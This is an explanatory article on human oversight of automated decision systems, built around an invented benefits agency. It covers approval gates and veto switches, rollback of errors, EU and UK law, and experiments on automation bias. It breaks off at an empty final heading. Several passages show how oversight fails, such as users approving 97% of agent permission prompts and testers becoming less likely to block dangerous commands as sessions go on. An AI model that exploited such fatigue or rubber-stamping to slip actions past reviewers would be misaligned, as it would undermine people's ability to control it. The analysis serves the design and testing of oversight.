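# Human-in-the-loop control of automated decision systems, and how their errors are rolled back and corrected

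## The decision loop and the places a person can hold in it

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, a transaction or an action, or produces a score or recommendation used to make one. Banks use such systems to approve credit, employers to screen applicants, and public agencies to check who qualifies for a benefit. Some systems follow rules that people wrote by hand, and others use machine learning to derive rules from past cases. All of them make mistakes, and organisations commonly place people in or beside the process to catch them, an arrangement usually called "human in the loop". The protection this gives depends on what the person can stop or change, and on what the organisation can still reverse after a mistake gets through.

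*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, where the person must prevent unintended harm; to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and to machine learning, where people's labels and corrections become training material. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), the philosopher Kevin Baum and the legal scholar Johann Laux object that the phrase covers both an annotator who labels the examples a learning program is least certain about and a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation. The annotator shapes what the program learns, while the manager may never change an outcome, so an order to "put a human in the loop" leaves the person's role and influence largely unspecified.

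### One claim through the loop

Consider an invented benefits agency that handles 100,000 claims a year, of which 5,000 are ineligible. Its model flags 6,000 claims as suspect, 3,000 of them wrongly, and a reviewer sees each flag before the agency suspends payment. The rest of the picture follows by subtraction:

| Invented agency, claims per year | Ineligible | Eligible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
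| Flagged | 3,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Not flagged | 2,000 | 92,000 | 94,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

One of the 3,000 wrong flags, whose details are also invented, concerns a part-time cleaner whose employer paid two months' wages on one date. The agency's computer collects her claim form and a payroll report that shows double her usual income for March. From this input data, the model computes a score of 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, which estimates how closely her claim resembles past ineligible ones.

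Someone at the agency chose a threshold of 0.75, and any claim that scores at or above it is flagged. With a threshold of 0.85, the cleaner would have received her money without anyone looking at her file. A lower threshold flags more ineligible claims but also more eligible ones, so the people who set it make part of the decision in every case.

The flag puts her claim in a reviewer's queue. The reviewer can confirm the flag or clear it. Clearing it would be an override, in which a person replaces the system's output with a different decision. This reviewer sees the payroll figure and confirms the flag. The payment system suspends her benefit, and the case file records the outcome as "ineligible". Next year the agency closes the loop by retraining the model on old files, including hers. If she has not appealed, nothing in her file distinguishes her from a claimant who hid income, so the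 wrong decision enters the training data as a correct example and can lead to more errors.

Human review is one step in this chain. The reviewer never sees the 94,000 unflagged claims, so even careful review cannot find the 2,000 ineligible ones among them. The reviewer also does not choose the threshold or the training files.

### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux replace the spatial picture of a person "in" or "on" the loop with a causal test of whether the process would issue a decision without that person. A person is in the loop, and acts as a gate, if the process cannot issue any decision without their contribution. Baum and Laux call this role constitutive. A person is on the loop, and acts as a switch, if the process issues decisions by default but the person can prevent, modify or override them. They call this role corrective.

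The agency's reviewer is a gate, so if the whole review team fell ill, the queue would grow and the agency would suspend nobody. The reviewer would become a switch if the agency changed only one rule, so that every flag took effect after 48 hours unless a reviewer objected. With no reviewers working for a year, 6,000 suspensions would then go through, half of them wrong.

A designer can tell which role a person holds by checking what happens when nobody answers a request for approval. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) describes a design for controlling AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) inside companies. In this design, the software terminates or holds an action if its approval request times out. HiveMQ's product documentation, *Set Human Oversight*, describes a "controlled" lane, in which an agent acts only after explicit approval, and a "supervised"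 lane, in which the agent waits for a set period and then applies the timeout action the customer has selected. If the customer selects "proceed", the agent no longer needs the person's approval, and the person can only stop the action before the period ends.

Older scales of automation do not treat approval and veto as different kinds of arrangement. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on the remote control of underwater vehicles, introduced a ten-level scale from full human control to full automation. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) applied such levels separately to the different functions a system performs. At its level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, the human has a limited time to veto before the computer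 acts. The scale treats this as one more step in machine authority, but the two arrangements differ causally because the computer acts if the human does nothing at level 6 and does not act at level 5. Baum and Laux offer their test as a complement to the scale, which remains useful because veto windows of five seconds and five days are both switches, yet the difference matters a good deal to the person using them.

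Airline pilots call the same two arrangements "management by consent" and "management by exception". *Automation management strategies* surveyed 206 pilots, who strongly preferred consent and most often cited control as the reason. Their preference shifted towards exception under high time pressure, under high workload and for less critical tasks. The survey recorded stated preferences and did not measure which arrangement produced fewer errors. But the answers suggest how gates disappear in practice. A gate requires attention for every decision, so an overloaded office will be tempted to replace it with a veto just when its staff have the least time to use one.

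The result of the causal test also depends on which process one tests. Baum and Laux describe an automated car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to step in. The same driver is a gate for lane changes, a switch for routing, and, for emergency braking, at most someone who adjusted the sensitivity beforehand. Likewise, when the invented agency says it has "a human in the loop", this is true only of the 6,000 flagged claims, not of the 94,000 that the computer pays without anyone's involvement.

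A person's authority to stop an action must also work in practice. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026), which sorts the kinds of authority people hold over automated actions, counts a negative opinion as a veto only if the person giving it has enough control to block the action. A benefits reviewer who types "I disagree" into a comment box while the suspension goes ahead has only an advisory role. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for EU institutions, describes a real case in Poland's employment service. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm there sorted jobseekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers had the authority to override it, but some local managers, fearing scrutiny from above, discouraged overrides or prohibited them, and where overrides were prohibited, the advisers'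 authority was only formal.

### Correction during, after and before the decision

Baum and Laux distinguish three corrective roles for a person on the loop, according to when the person intervenes. In the synchronous role, the person monitors operations and can step in before a decision takes effect. In the asynchronous role, the person periodically reviews decisions and changes how the system will behave in future. In the anticipatory role, the person sets limits before the system operates.

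At the invented agency, a duty supervisor who can cancel a suspension before the evening payment run holds the synchronous role. If the agency held all its suspensions for a week and released them after a batch review, Baum and Laux would still call the review synchronous, "with latency", because the reviewer can act on each decision before it takes effect. The role's weakness is that somebody watching a process that mostly runs well has to stay alert without the engagement that comes from taking part in it. The US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) already described automation as creating jobs with very high responsibility and very little to do.

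An auditor who reads 200 closed cases every month works asynchronously, reviewing decisions after they have been issued. If the auditor notices the double payroll date and persuades the agency to retrain the model, next year's claimants benefit, but the cleaner's payment stays suspended until someone separately reopens her case. The EDPS raises the same problem about sampling in high-volume systems, and adds that people whose cases fall outside the sample may suffer errors nobody notices. Periodic review is nonetheless a common form of oversight work. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of how interfaces affect oversight work, describes its own setting as one of periodic review.

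In the anticipatory role, by contrast, a person sets limits on the system in advance. The agency might rule that no flag based on a single month's payroll data can lead to a suspension, which would have spared the cleaner without anyone opening her file. Baum and Laux distinguish this role from ordinary design by requiring that the limits apply to a live system in its particular setting and that the person can inspect the results and revise the limits. They think the role may remain workable for AI agents that act too fast, or on too large a scale, for anyone to review individual actions. That seems right, but a limit set in advance covers only the errors that somebody foresaw, and people tend to discover details like the double payroll date afterwards.

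One person may hold several of these roles. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes a feature of Claude Code, the company's AI coding agent, in which the user acts first as a gate, by reviewing, editing and approving a whole plan before anything happens, and then as a switch, by being able to intervene while the agent carries it out. Baum and Laux regard such combinations as a design problem, because a person who must act for the work to proceed is part of the process and has less critical distance from it. Where no second person is available at the point of decision, they suggest having an independent overseer at another level review aggregate patterns, or showing the person where their judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

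### The person who approves everything

If the agency's reviewer clicks "confirm" on all 6,000 flags, the reviewer passes the causal test every time, because no suspension is issued without the click. The agency then suspends 6,000 payments, 3,000 of them wrongly. It would have suspended the same payments without a reviewer, so the reviewer has no effect on which decisions the agency makes.

For this reason Baum and Laux reserve "human oversight" for a stricter condition. An overseer must be systematically prepared, and able to monitor operations consciously and intervene to reduce the AI system's risks substantially. They also argue that oversight is always a corrective role, even when the overseer is also a gate. This last claim is open to doubt, because a reviewer who reads the payslips and clears 2,500 of the wrong flags is correcting errors by acting as the gate, and it is unclear what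 anyone gains by calling that a second role. The EDPS's definition requires active monitoring, evaluation of the system's decisions and the ability to intervene, but it doesn't require the person to stand outside the default chain. In both accounts, a person's position in the process is no evidence of that person's effect on it, and this matters more to a designer than the disagreement does. Legal tests of human involvement differ in whether they require the position or the effect.

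Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the program's permission prompts. By itself, this figure is weak evidence that people approve out of habit, because most of the commands are probably harmless. The company therefore had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt in each session displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of such commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

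These are a company's own figures, published to support replacing the prompts with an automated check, and the testers worked in a test environment where they had little to lose. Low stakes might explain a poor result overall, but they explain the decline less well, since the stakes were no lower at the end of a session than at the start. Claude Code's users also reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, so the gate seems to fail particularly where requests are small and frequent.

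High agreement also occurs outside software. The EDPS cites an external audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. How to interpret such a rate depends on how often the system is right. At the invented agency, a reviewer who confirmed 97% of flags would clear 180 of them, and so could correct at most 6% of the 3,000 wrong ones. If only 3% of the flags were wrong, a reviewer who made no mistakes would also confirm 97%.

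Baum and Laux ask whether the reviewer could have formed the same judgement by independent means. A reviewer who can telephone the cleaner's employer could, but one who sees only the score and a highlighted payroll figure has little evidence to check the system's output against. This problem is separate from automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong.

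### Four things that may need reverting

If the cleaner complains and the agency discovers the payroll error, "putting it right" can mean any of four operations, each on a different object.

| What the agency reverts | How it does so | What stays as it was |
|---|---|---|
| A single decision | A caseworker lifts the cleaner's suspension | The model, which will score the same payroll pattern the same way; any copy of her file marked "ineligible" in the training data; her unpaid rent |
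| A model or program version | Engineers reinstall last year's version, a step known as rollback | Every suspension already in force; the false entries in the data |
| Stored data | A clerk corrects the payroll figure and the recorded outcome | The running model, which the agency trained on the old entries; the suspension, until someone decides the claim again |
| An effect in the world | The agency pays the arrears and her landlord's late fee, a compensating action (a new action that offsets the effect of one that nobody can erase) | The model and the data; the weeks she spent without money |

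The reason is much the same in each row. Each of these things came from an earlier state of another: the model from the data, the decision from the model's score, and the missed rent from the decision. Changing the source afterwards does not update what came from it. A trained model is a set of numbers calculated at one time from one set of files, and scoring a claim does not use those files again. Correcting a file therefore does not change the model until someone retrains it. Likewise, a rollback changes the score the next claimant will get but does not change a letter that the agency posted in April.

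Partial repairs can also let an error return or leave it in place for other people. If the engineers restore the old model but the cleaner is still marked "ineligible" in her file, the next retraining will use the same false example again. If the caseworker lifts only her suspension, everyone else whose employer paid two months at once stays suspended, because they have not complained. To find them, the agency needs lineage, a record of which model version, data and person produced each decision and where that decision was later used.

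## Deciding which decisions need a person

It is usually less work to stop a wrong suspension before it takes effect than to trace and repair it months later. But reviewing cases takes time, and an organisation that decides 100,000 claims a year cannot spend long on each. It therefore has to choose between a gate on every case, a gate on selected cases, a switch, and no person. The table applies each choice to the invented agency, assuming one review takes 15 minutes.

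| Arrangement | At the invented agency | Reviewers' time per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gate on every case | A reviewer approves each of the 100,000 claims | 25,000 hours |
| Gate on selected cases | A reviewer sees the 6,000 flags; the computer pays the other 94,000 claims | 1,500 hours |
| Switch | Each suspension takes effect after 48 hours unless a reviewer cancels it | Anything from 0 to 1,500 hours, depending on how many flags reviewers open |
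| No person | The computer suspends all 6,000 flagged claims | None until people complain |

Full automation seems to be rare where the stakes are high. *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, cites Bank of England figures for 2024. About 55% of the AI applications in UK financial firms involved automated decision-making, but only 2% of those were fully autonomous.

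### Criteria for placing a person

The severity of an error depends partly on who suffers it. The part-time cleaner may lose her home after a month's suspension that would only inconvenience a claimant with savings. In its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO gives the example of an automatic freeze on a bank account, and advises organisations to protect everyone affected by a type of decision unless they can confidently identify the people it will hurt. Severity also depends on the direction of the error. The agency puts a gate on suspensions but not on payments, which makes sense if a wrong suspension does more harm than a wrong payment.

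Whether a harm can be reversed can matter more than how severe it is. If the agency could restore a payment the next morning with no lasting loss to the claimant, a switch might be enough, even for large sums. A gate is worth more where the agency can only offset the harm afterwards or can do nothing about it.

A gate also works only for decisions that can wait. Card fraud checks happen while the customer stands at the till, whereas a benefits agency can take a week to review a suspension, though it will pay an extra week's benefit to some people who are not entitled to it. Designers should work out what would be lost by waiting before they accept that a process is too fast for a gate. If an action is too fast to review, and its errors are severe and permanent, the remaining options are to set limits in advance or not to automate it.

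Reviewing more decisions takes more time, and when nearly all outputs are right, even a low false alarm rate can do more harm than the review prevents. Suppose the agency extended its gate to the 94,000 unflagged claims, and that reviewers caught 20% of the wrong outputs and wrongly overturned 1% of the right ones (both rates are invented). The review would take 23,500 hours, catch 400 of the 2,000 ineligible claims, and wrongly stop 920 of the 92,000 eligible ones.

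The last criterion is whether the person has, or can get, information the model lacks. In an example from the ICO, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The manager may know that the employee had agreed to different hours. A benefits reviewer can learn something similar by phoning the cleaner's employer, but only if the agency allows time for the call.

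### What a person adds, and for what purpose

In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that a system combining people and algorithms has problems of its own and needs its own regulation. They use the term "MABA-MABA trap" for the mistake of assuming that such a system will have both the speed and consistency of computers and people's understanding of context. The term comes from the lists that engineers once drew up of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into the trap when they respond to a weakness in an algorithm by adding a person. The three scholars say they disagree among themselves about how far to trust either people or algorithms, but they point to railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as models for regulating the combination.

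Suppose that a reviewer working alone misjudges one eligible claim in ten. That reviewer would probably misjudge far more than 300 of the agency's 3,000 wrongly flagged claims, even without looking at the model's score, because these are the eligible claims that look suspicious. The payroll report that misled the model about the cleaner, for example, will also mislead a reviewer who has little else to read. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), a study of consumer lending that drew on roundtables and expert interviews, adds that working with a system brings automation bias and a gradual loss of skill.

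*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which combinations of people and AI did significantly worse overall than the better of the two alone. There were losses on decision tasks and gains on creative tasks. Combinations also gained where the AI did not outperform people, and lost where it did. This is a demanding comparison, since a team can do worse than the AI alone and still do better than the unaided person. Even so, the result supports asking what a person knows before giving them a role in a decision.

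Correcting errors is also only one reason to involve somebody. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles, and one person may hold several:

| Role | What the person is there to do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Correct errors or bias, or adapt the output to unusual circumstances |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails |
| Justificatory | Supply reasons that make the decision more legitimate |
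| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the people whom the decision affects |
| Accountability | Bear responsibility or liability |
| Stand-in | Represent human values, or show that someone has attended to them |
| Friction | Slow the process down |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job for a human being |
| Interface | Help people to deal with the system |

Züger and colleagues propose adding a role for handling special cases, and a broader understanding of resilience.

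A designer who doesn't choose among these roles may put the person in the wrong place. Someone who is there to protect the cleaner's dignity has to speak to her, which a reviewer in a back office never does. A slow reviewer can provide friction without correcting any errors. The accountability role is the easiest to abuse, because a person can be blamed for a decision they had no means of changing. Züger and colleagues object to assigning liability in this way.

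### Routing cases by the model's confidence

When there are too many cases for a person to approve each one before the system acts, the organisation needs a rule for choosing which to review. A common rule uses the model's score. The invented agency might automatically pay every claim that scores below 0.40, automatically suspend every claim above 0.95, and send the rest to a reviewer. The reasoning is that the model is unsure about claims with middling scores, so review is most likely to change the outcome for those claims.

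The rule depends on what the scores mean. A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency, so that 95% of the claims scored at 0.95 turn out to be ineligible. Even then, 1,000 automatic suspensions at that score would include about 50 wrong ones, and reviewers would see none of them under the routing rule. The agency's scores are not calibrated. It flags claims at 0.75 or above, so at least 75% of its flags would be right if the scores were calibrated, but only 50% are. If the agency treated these scores as probabilities, it would exempt cases from review based on overstated confidence.

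Routing fails most seriously when the model assigns high confidence to a wrong answer. The cleaner's double payment produced a score of 0.81, which would still send her claim to a reviewer under the new rule. Suppose a colleague's employer paid four months' wages on one date, and his claim scores 0.97. His score is higher because his payroll record is more misleading, and the agency suspends his benefit without review. The model assumes the payroll record shows what he earned that month, and its score doesn't measure the chance that this assumption is wrong. Similarly, a fraudulent claim that looks ordinary gets a low score, and the agency pays it without review.

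Recalibrating the scores would not solve this, because calibrated scores can be accurate on average and still be wrong for the particular kind of claim that the payroll error affects. The agency needs some grounds for review that do not depend on the score. It could send a claim to a person when the claim form and the payroll report disagree, when a suspension would remove a household's only income, or when the employer uses a pay pattern that is rare in the old files. The agency would also need to audit a random sample of its automated decisions to find errors that these rules miss.

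### How a fixed budget sets the depth of review

Reviewing 6,000 flags a year at 15 minutes each takes 1,500 hours, which is one reviewer doing six hours of casework a day for 250 working days. At one hour each, it takes 6,000 hours, or four reviewers. Fifteen minutes is enough to compare the claim form with the payroll report. An hour might also allow a call to the employer, which would clear the cleaner.

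If the agency pays for one reviewer, it has in effect chosen the 15-minute review. About 24 flags arrive each working day. A reviewer who spent an hour on each would finish six, and the queue would grow by 18 a day. Since the agency suspends nobody before review, ineligible claimants in the queue would keep receiving money, and managers would soon ask for quicker work. The time available per case is the hours in the budget divided by the number of cases. If the team that runs the model lowered the threshold and flags rose to 9,000, each review would shrink to ten minutes without anyone having decided to shorten it.

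The agency could instead review fewer flags in more depth. Suppose a 15-minute review catches 20% of wrong flags and a one-hour review catches 70%. Suppose also that reviewers never clear a correct flag and that the agency picks the flags for longer review at random. These rates are invented too, and a real agency would have to measure its own.

| Use of reviewers' time | Hours | Wrong suspensions | Ineligible claims paid despite a flag |
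|---|---|---|---|
| All 6,000 flags, 15 minutes each | 1,500 | 2,400 | 0 |
| 1,500 flags, one hour each; the agency suspends the rest | 1,500 | 2,475 | 0 |
| 1,500 flags, one hour each; the agency pays the rest | 1,500 | 225 | 2,250 |
| All 6,000 flags, one hour each | 6,000 | 900 | 0 |

On these figures, the default for unreviewed cases matters far more than how the agency divides its 1,500 hours. Selecting flags that are more likely to be wrong would help a little. Half of all 6,000 flags are wrong, and longer reviews of 1,500 correct more errors than short reviews of all 6,000 once more than 57% of the selected flags are wrong. An agency that finds both defaults unacceptable must pay for more review or send fewer claims to review, by raising the threshold or improving the model.

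### What the law asks

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. An EU benefits agency could therefore suspend payments with no person involved if legislation authorised it. Otherwise a person must make the decision, and European data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that the human involvement must be more than "a token review".

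Those authorities also read Article 22 as a prohibition, which binds an organisation even if nobody complains. According to Rijo, the European Commission later tried to change that reading. His October 2026 account still gives Article 22's original conditions and exceptions, and reports no adopted amendment.

The EU's Court of Justice broadened the scope of Article 22 in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023 (C-634/21), which concerned a German credit bureau. According to Rijo, a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the bank or landlord who receives it "draws strongly" on it, so the bureau comes under Article 22 along with the lender. Züger and colleagues conclude more broadly that a process counts as automated whenever the person in it merely accepts the system's recommendation. Their reading goes further than the ruling, which was about scores passed between companies, but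 it fits the authorities' rejection of token review. On either view, a firm that sold scores to the invented agency could not assume that the agency's reviewer exempted those scores from Article 22.

The European Data Protection Board records a Dutch fine of €824,990,000 on the transport company Uber for unlawful automated decision-making and for giving drivers too little information about profiling. *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026), a report by the news site Nairametrics, says the case concerned temporary suspensions for suspected fraud and the deactivation of drivers with low ratings. Uber called the fine disproportionate, said it would appeal, and said it had ended both practices by 2022, four years before the decision.

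The UK has moved away from prohibition. Since 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR have allowed significant automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, including a right to human intervention. Tighter restrictions apply to sensitive data such as health records. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which made the change, defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling.

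The same Act sets a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human being an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. The reviewer who confirms all 6,000 flags would pass this test, because they could have rejected any of the flags, but could fail the test in Article 22A.

The ICO's draft guidance of 31 March 2026 gives the ordinary UK test more content. The person should:

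- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome, with discretion and authority to alter it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects this human involvement in every decision about a person, before the organisation applies it. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have had none, and designing the system does not count as involvement. A switch that lets most decisions through unread would presumably fail for the same reason as spot checks, and so would limits set in advance, however sensible they are as engineering. The rules also cover the agency's 94,000 automatic payments, because the ICO treats approving a benefit as a legal effect, just like refusing one. The agency may still make these payments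 automatically, but it must give the claimants the safeguards.

The guidance is not yet final. The ICO has closed its consultation and scheduled the final text for winter 2026, and its report *AdTech 3.0*, dated 13 November 2026, still lists the guidance as forthcoming. A statutory code will follow, and courts must take it into account. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the code is not expected to take effect before 2027.

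The EU's AI Act has two main provisions on human oversight, summarised in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026). Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret their output, override them and stop them. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. On this summary, neither provision requires a person to approve every case, and a workable stop switch could satisfy both. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for systems in listed fields such as employment, credit and education from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

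Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, points out that Article 14 requires a capability, while a regulator can observe only procedures, such as appointing someone and holding a training course. The ICO's criteria have the same problem. A file can record that a trained reviewer with full authority spent 15 minutes on the cleaner's claim, and the record would look much the same whether or not the reviewer had thought about it.

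### Whether oversight rules do more harm than good

Ben Green's article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) makes a stronger objection. In the passages that Wilson and colleagues quote, Green argues that such policies rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He adds that the policies do harm because they "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government" and let agencies escape responsibility for the results. By this argument, the invented agency might never have launched a model whose flags are wrong half the time without being able to promise that a reviewer would see each one.

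Article 22 gives organisations a reason to add a person for show, because it applies only to solely automated decisions and a nominal reviewer may appear to take a system outside it. Züger and colleagues say that the article has led to the pro forma inclusion of people. In the UK, an ICO report based on work with more than 30 employers also found that many called their recruitment tools "decision support" although there was often no meaningful human involvement, according to the law firm blog Inside Privacy. In its own impact assessment, the ICO infers from the low reported use of automated decision-making (1% of UK businesses in 2024) that many systems retain some human involvement. The report's finding casts doubt on that inference, because some businesses may have described their systems in the same way as the employers did.

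There is still a good case for keeping the rules. The loophole is widest where the law requires only that a person be present, and under both the ICO's draft and the 2017 European guidance, a token review does not count. The Dutch authority used Article 22 to fine Uber, and without a rule like it, a driver whose account a program had closed would have had less to rely on. People may also want a human decision for reasons unrelated to error rates, as the dignitary and accountability roles suggest. In a survey that the ICO cites, 91% of UK adults were concerned about computers making important decisions without human input.

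Green's objection still holds where nobody checks whether the review works. Crootof and colleagues describe his remedy as a shift from human to institutional oversight. Under that shift, the invented agency might have to prove before launch that the model and its reviewers together make acceptably few errors, and hold its managers answerable for the result. It could still keep the reviewers. If 15-minute reviews catch 600 of the 3,000 wrong flags, abolishing them would cut off another 600 people who are entitled to their money. But the agency should not cite those reviews as proof that the system is safe, because it would still wrongly suspend payments to the other 2,400.

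## Making human review work and testing that it does

The catch rates in the agency's staffing example, 20% for a 15-minute review and 70% for an hour, were only illustrations. Experiments with teachers, doctors, law students and online workers show what raises or lowers the real rate. They also show that the rate varies too much between tasks for an agency to safely rely on another study's figure, so each agency has to test its own reviewers.

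### What a reviewer needs

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) starts from four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer. The person must have the means to intervene, know enough to recognise a problem, be in control of their own conduct (not exhausted, for example), and be motivated to do the job properly. A benefits reviewer therefore needs evidence that doesn't come from the model, the time and skill to interpret it, the authority to overturn a flag, and no penalty for doing so. When one of these is missing, agreeing with the system becomes easier or safer than checking it.

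A reviewer needs independent evidence to check a flag. Automation bias appears when that evidence exists but takes effort to reach, as when a payslip is in another database. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to check independently.

Lack of time has a similar effect. Faas and colleagues ran workshops in which participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. A reviewer with so little time starts from the system's decision and changes it only if something looks obviously wrong.

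Reviewers need enough skill to understand the evidence they read. A reviewer who knows little about payroll may open the cleaner's payslip and not notice that it covers two pay periods. People who are unsure of their own judgement also have some reason to think the computer noticed something they missed. According to the same medical review, non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong outputs more often.

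Reviewers may lack authority in practice even when their job description includes it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but have no power to prevent it. Advisers in Poland's employment service whose managers prohibited overrides were in that position.

A penalty for overriding can be informal. If the agency traces every fraudulent payment back to the reviewer who cleared the claim, but never traces a wrong suspension back to the reviewer who confirmed it, a cautious reviewer will confirm doubtful flags. Requiring a written justification to clear a claim but only one click to confirm a flag has the same effect on a smaller scale.

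### Errors that reviewers let through

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of that kind of extra effort on 2,784 online workers. Each worker checked ten emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Some workers only had to mark a figure as incorrect, while others also had to type in the right one. Those with the extra step made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures.

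But they also changed fewer figures that were already right. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% without the extra step, and the difference disappeared in a model that controlled for other factors. Making overrides laborious therefore made them rarer without lowering average accuracy. An agency could still be worse off if a wrong suspension does more harm than a wrong payment.

The kind of error mattered much more. Participants corrected 82% of the figures with a spelling error, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or the wrong emissions category. They corrected only 31% of the errors when they had to apply the definitions they had been given to recognise them. The cleaner's case resembles this last kind, since the payroll figure is copied accurately but wrongly treated as one month's income. A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants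 made no meaningful difference, though it may have been too small.

Reviewers may not fully act on evidence even when it is in plain view. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a list marking each of its five answers right or wrong, so the teachers could work out the fair grade by counting. The exercise came with a grade of 5 out of 10, which the researchers attributed at random to a human colleague or an AI grader. This grade was too harsh for some teachers' exercises, which deserved 8, and too lenient for others, which deserved 2. The teachers then gave their own grade.

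When the grade was too harsh, teachers who attributed it to a colleague ended up an average of 1.38 points from the fair grade, compared with 1.58 points for those who attributed it to an AI. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22% (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). When the grade was too lenient, there was no significant difference between the two groups, but the confidence interval, −0.63 to 0.41, was wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh grades.

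This result is unwelcome for a benefits agency because a wrong suspension is a harsh error. But the AI label explains only a small part of what went wrong. Under either label, the final grade for the undervalued work kept about half of the original three-point error, even though the correct marking was on the page. The task was also easier than real grading, where nobody supplies the correct marking, and it affected no real student.

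Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the label's effect to teachers seeing the harsh AI grader as competent and responsible. This explanation is shaky because the teachers answered the questions about competence after they had graded, and on average they rated human graders as more able than AI graders in both situations.

Human reviewers can be less likely to correct large errors than small ones. In Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova summarise their experiment with 292 students at ETH Zurich. The students predicted how other people had done in a maths test, using short personal profiles and an estimate from either a statistical model or other people. The two sources gave almost identical estimates. The students were less likely to adjust estimates with larger errors, and when they did, they tended to make smaller adjustments. Overall, their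 adjustments made the final predictions less accurate.

The students knew little about the people whose scores they were predicting, so they had less basis for adjusting an estimate than a reviewer with a payslip would. The experiment is also relevant to Green's objection to oversight rules. When participants had to hand over the decision completely, 66% chose the algorithm over the human source, and letting them adjust its estimates raised this share by 7 percentage points. The chance to correct the algorithm therefore made people more willing to use it, even though their corrections did harm.

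Experience partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

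People trained in the weaknesses of AI can still be misled by its errors. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomized trial of automation bias among doctors using ChatGPT. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult the chatbot. The researchers gave one group error-free suggestions and inserted clinically significant errors into the other group's. The second group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

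Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the trial cannot show how much the course helped. It also compared bad advice with good advice, so it doesn't show whether doctors given bad advice would have done better with none. A simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals, cited in the medical education review, suggests they might have, because wrong recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below the unaided level.

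### Cases in which reviewers did better

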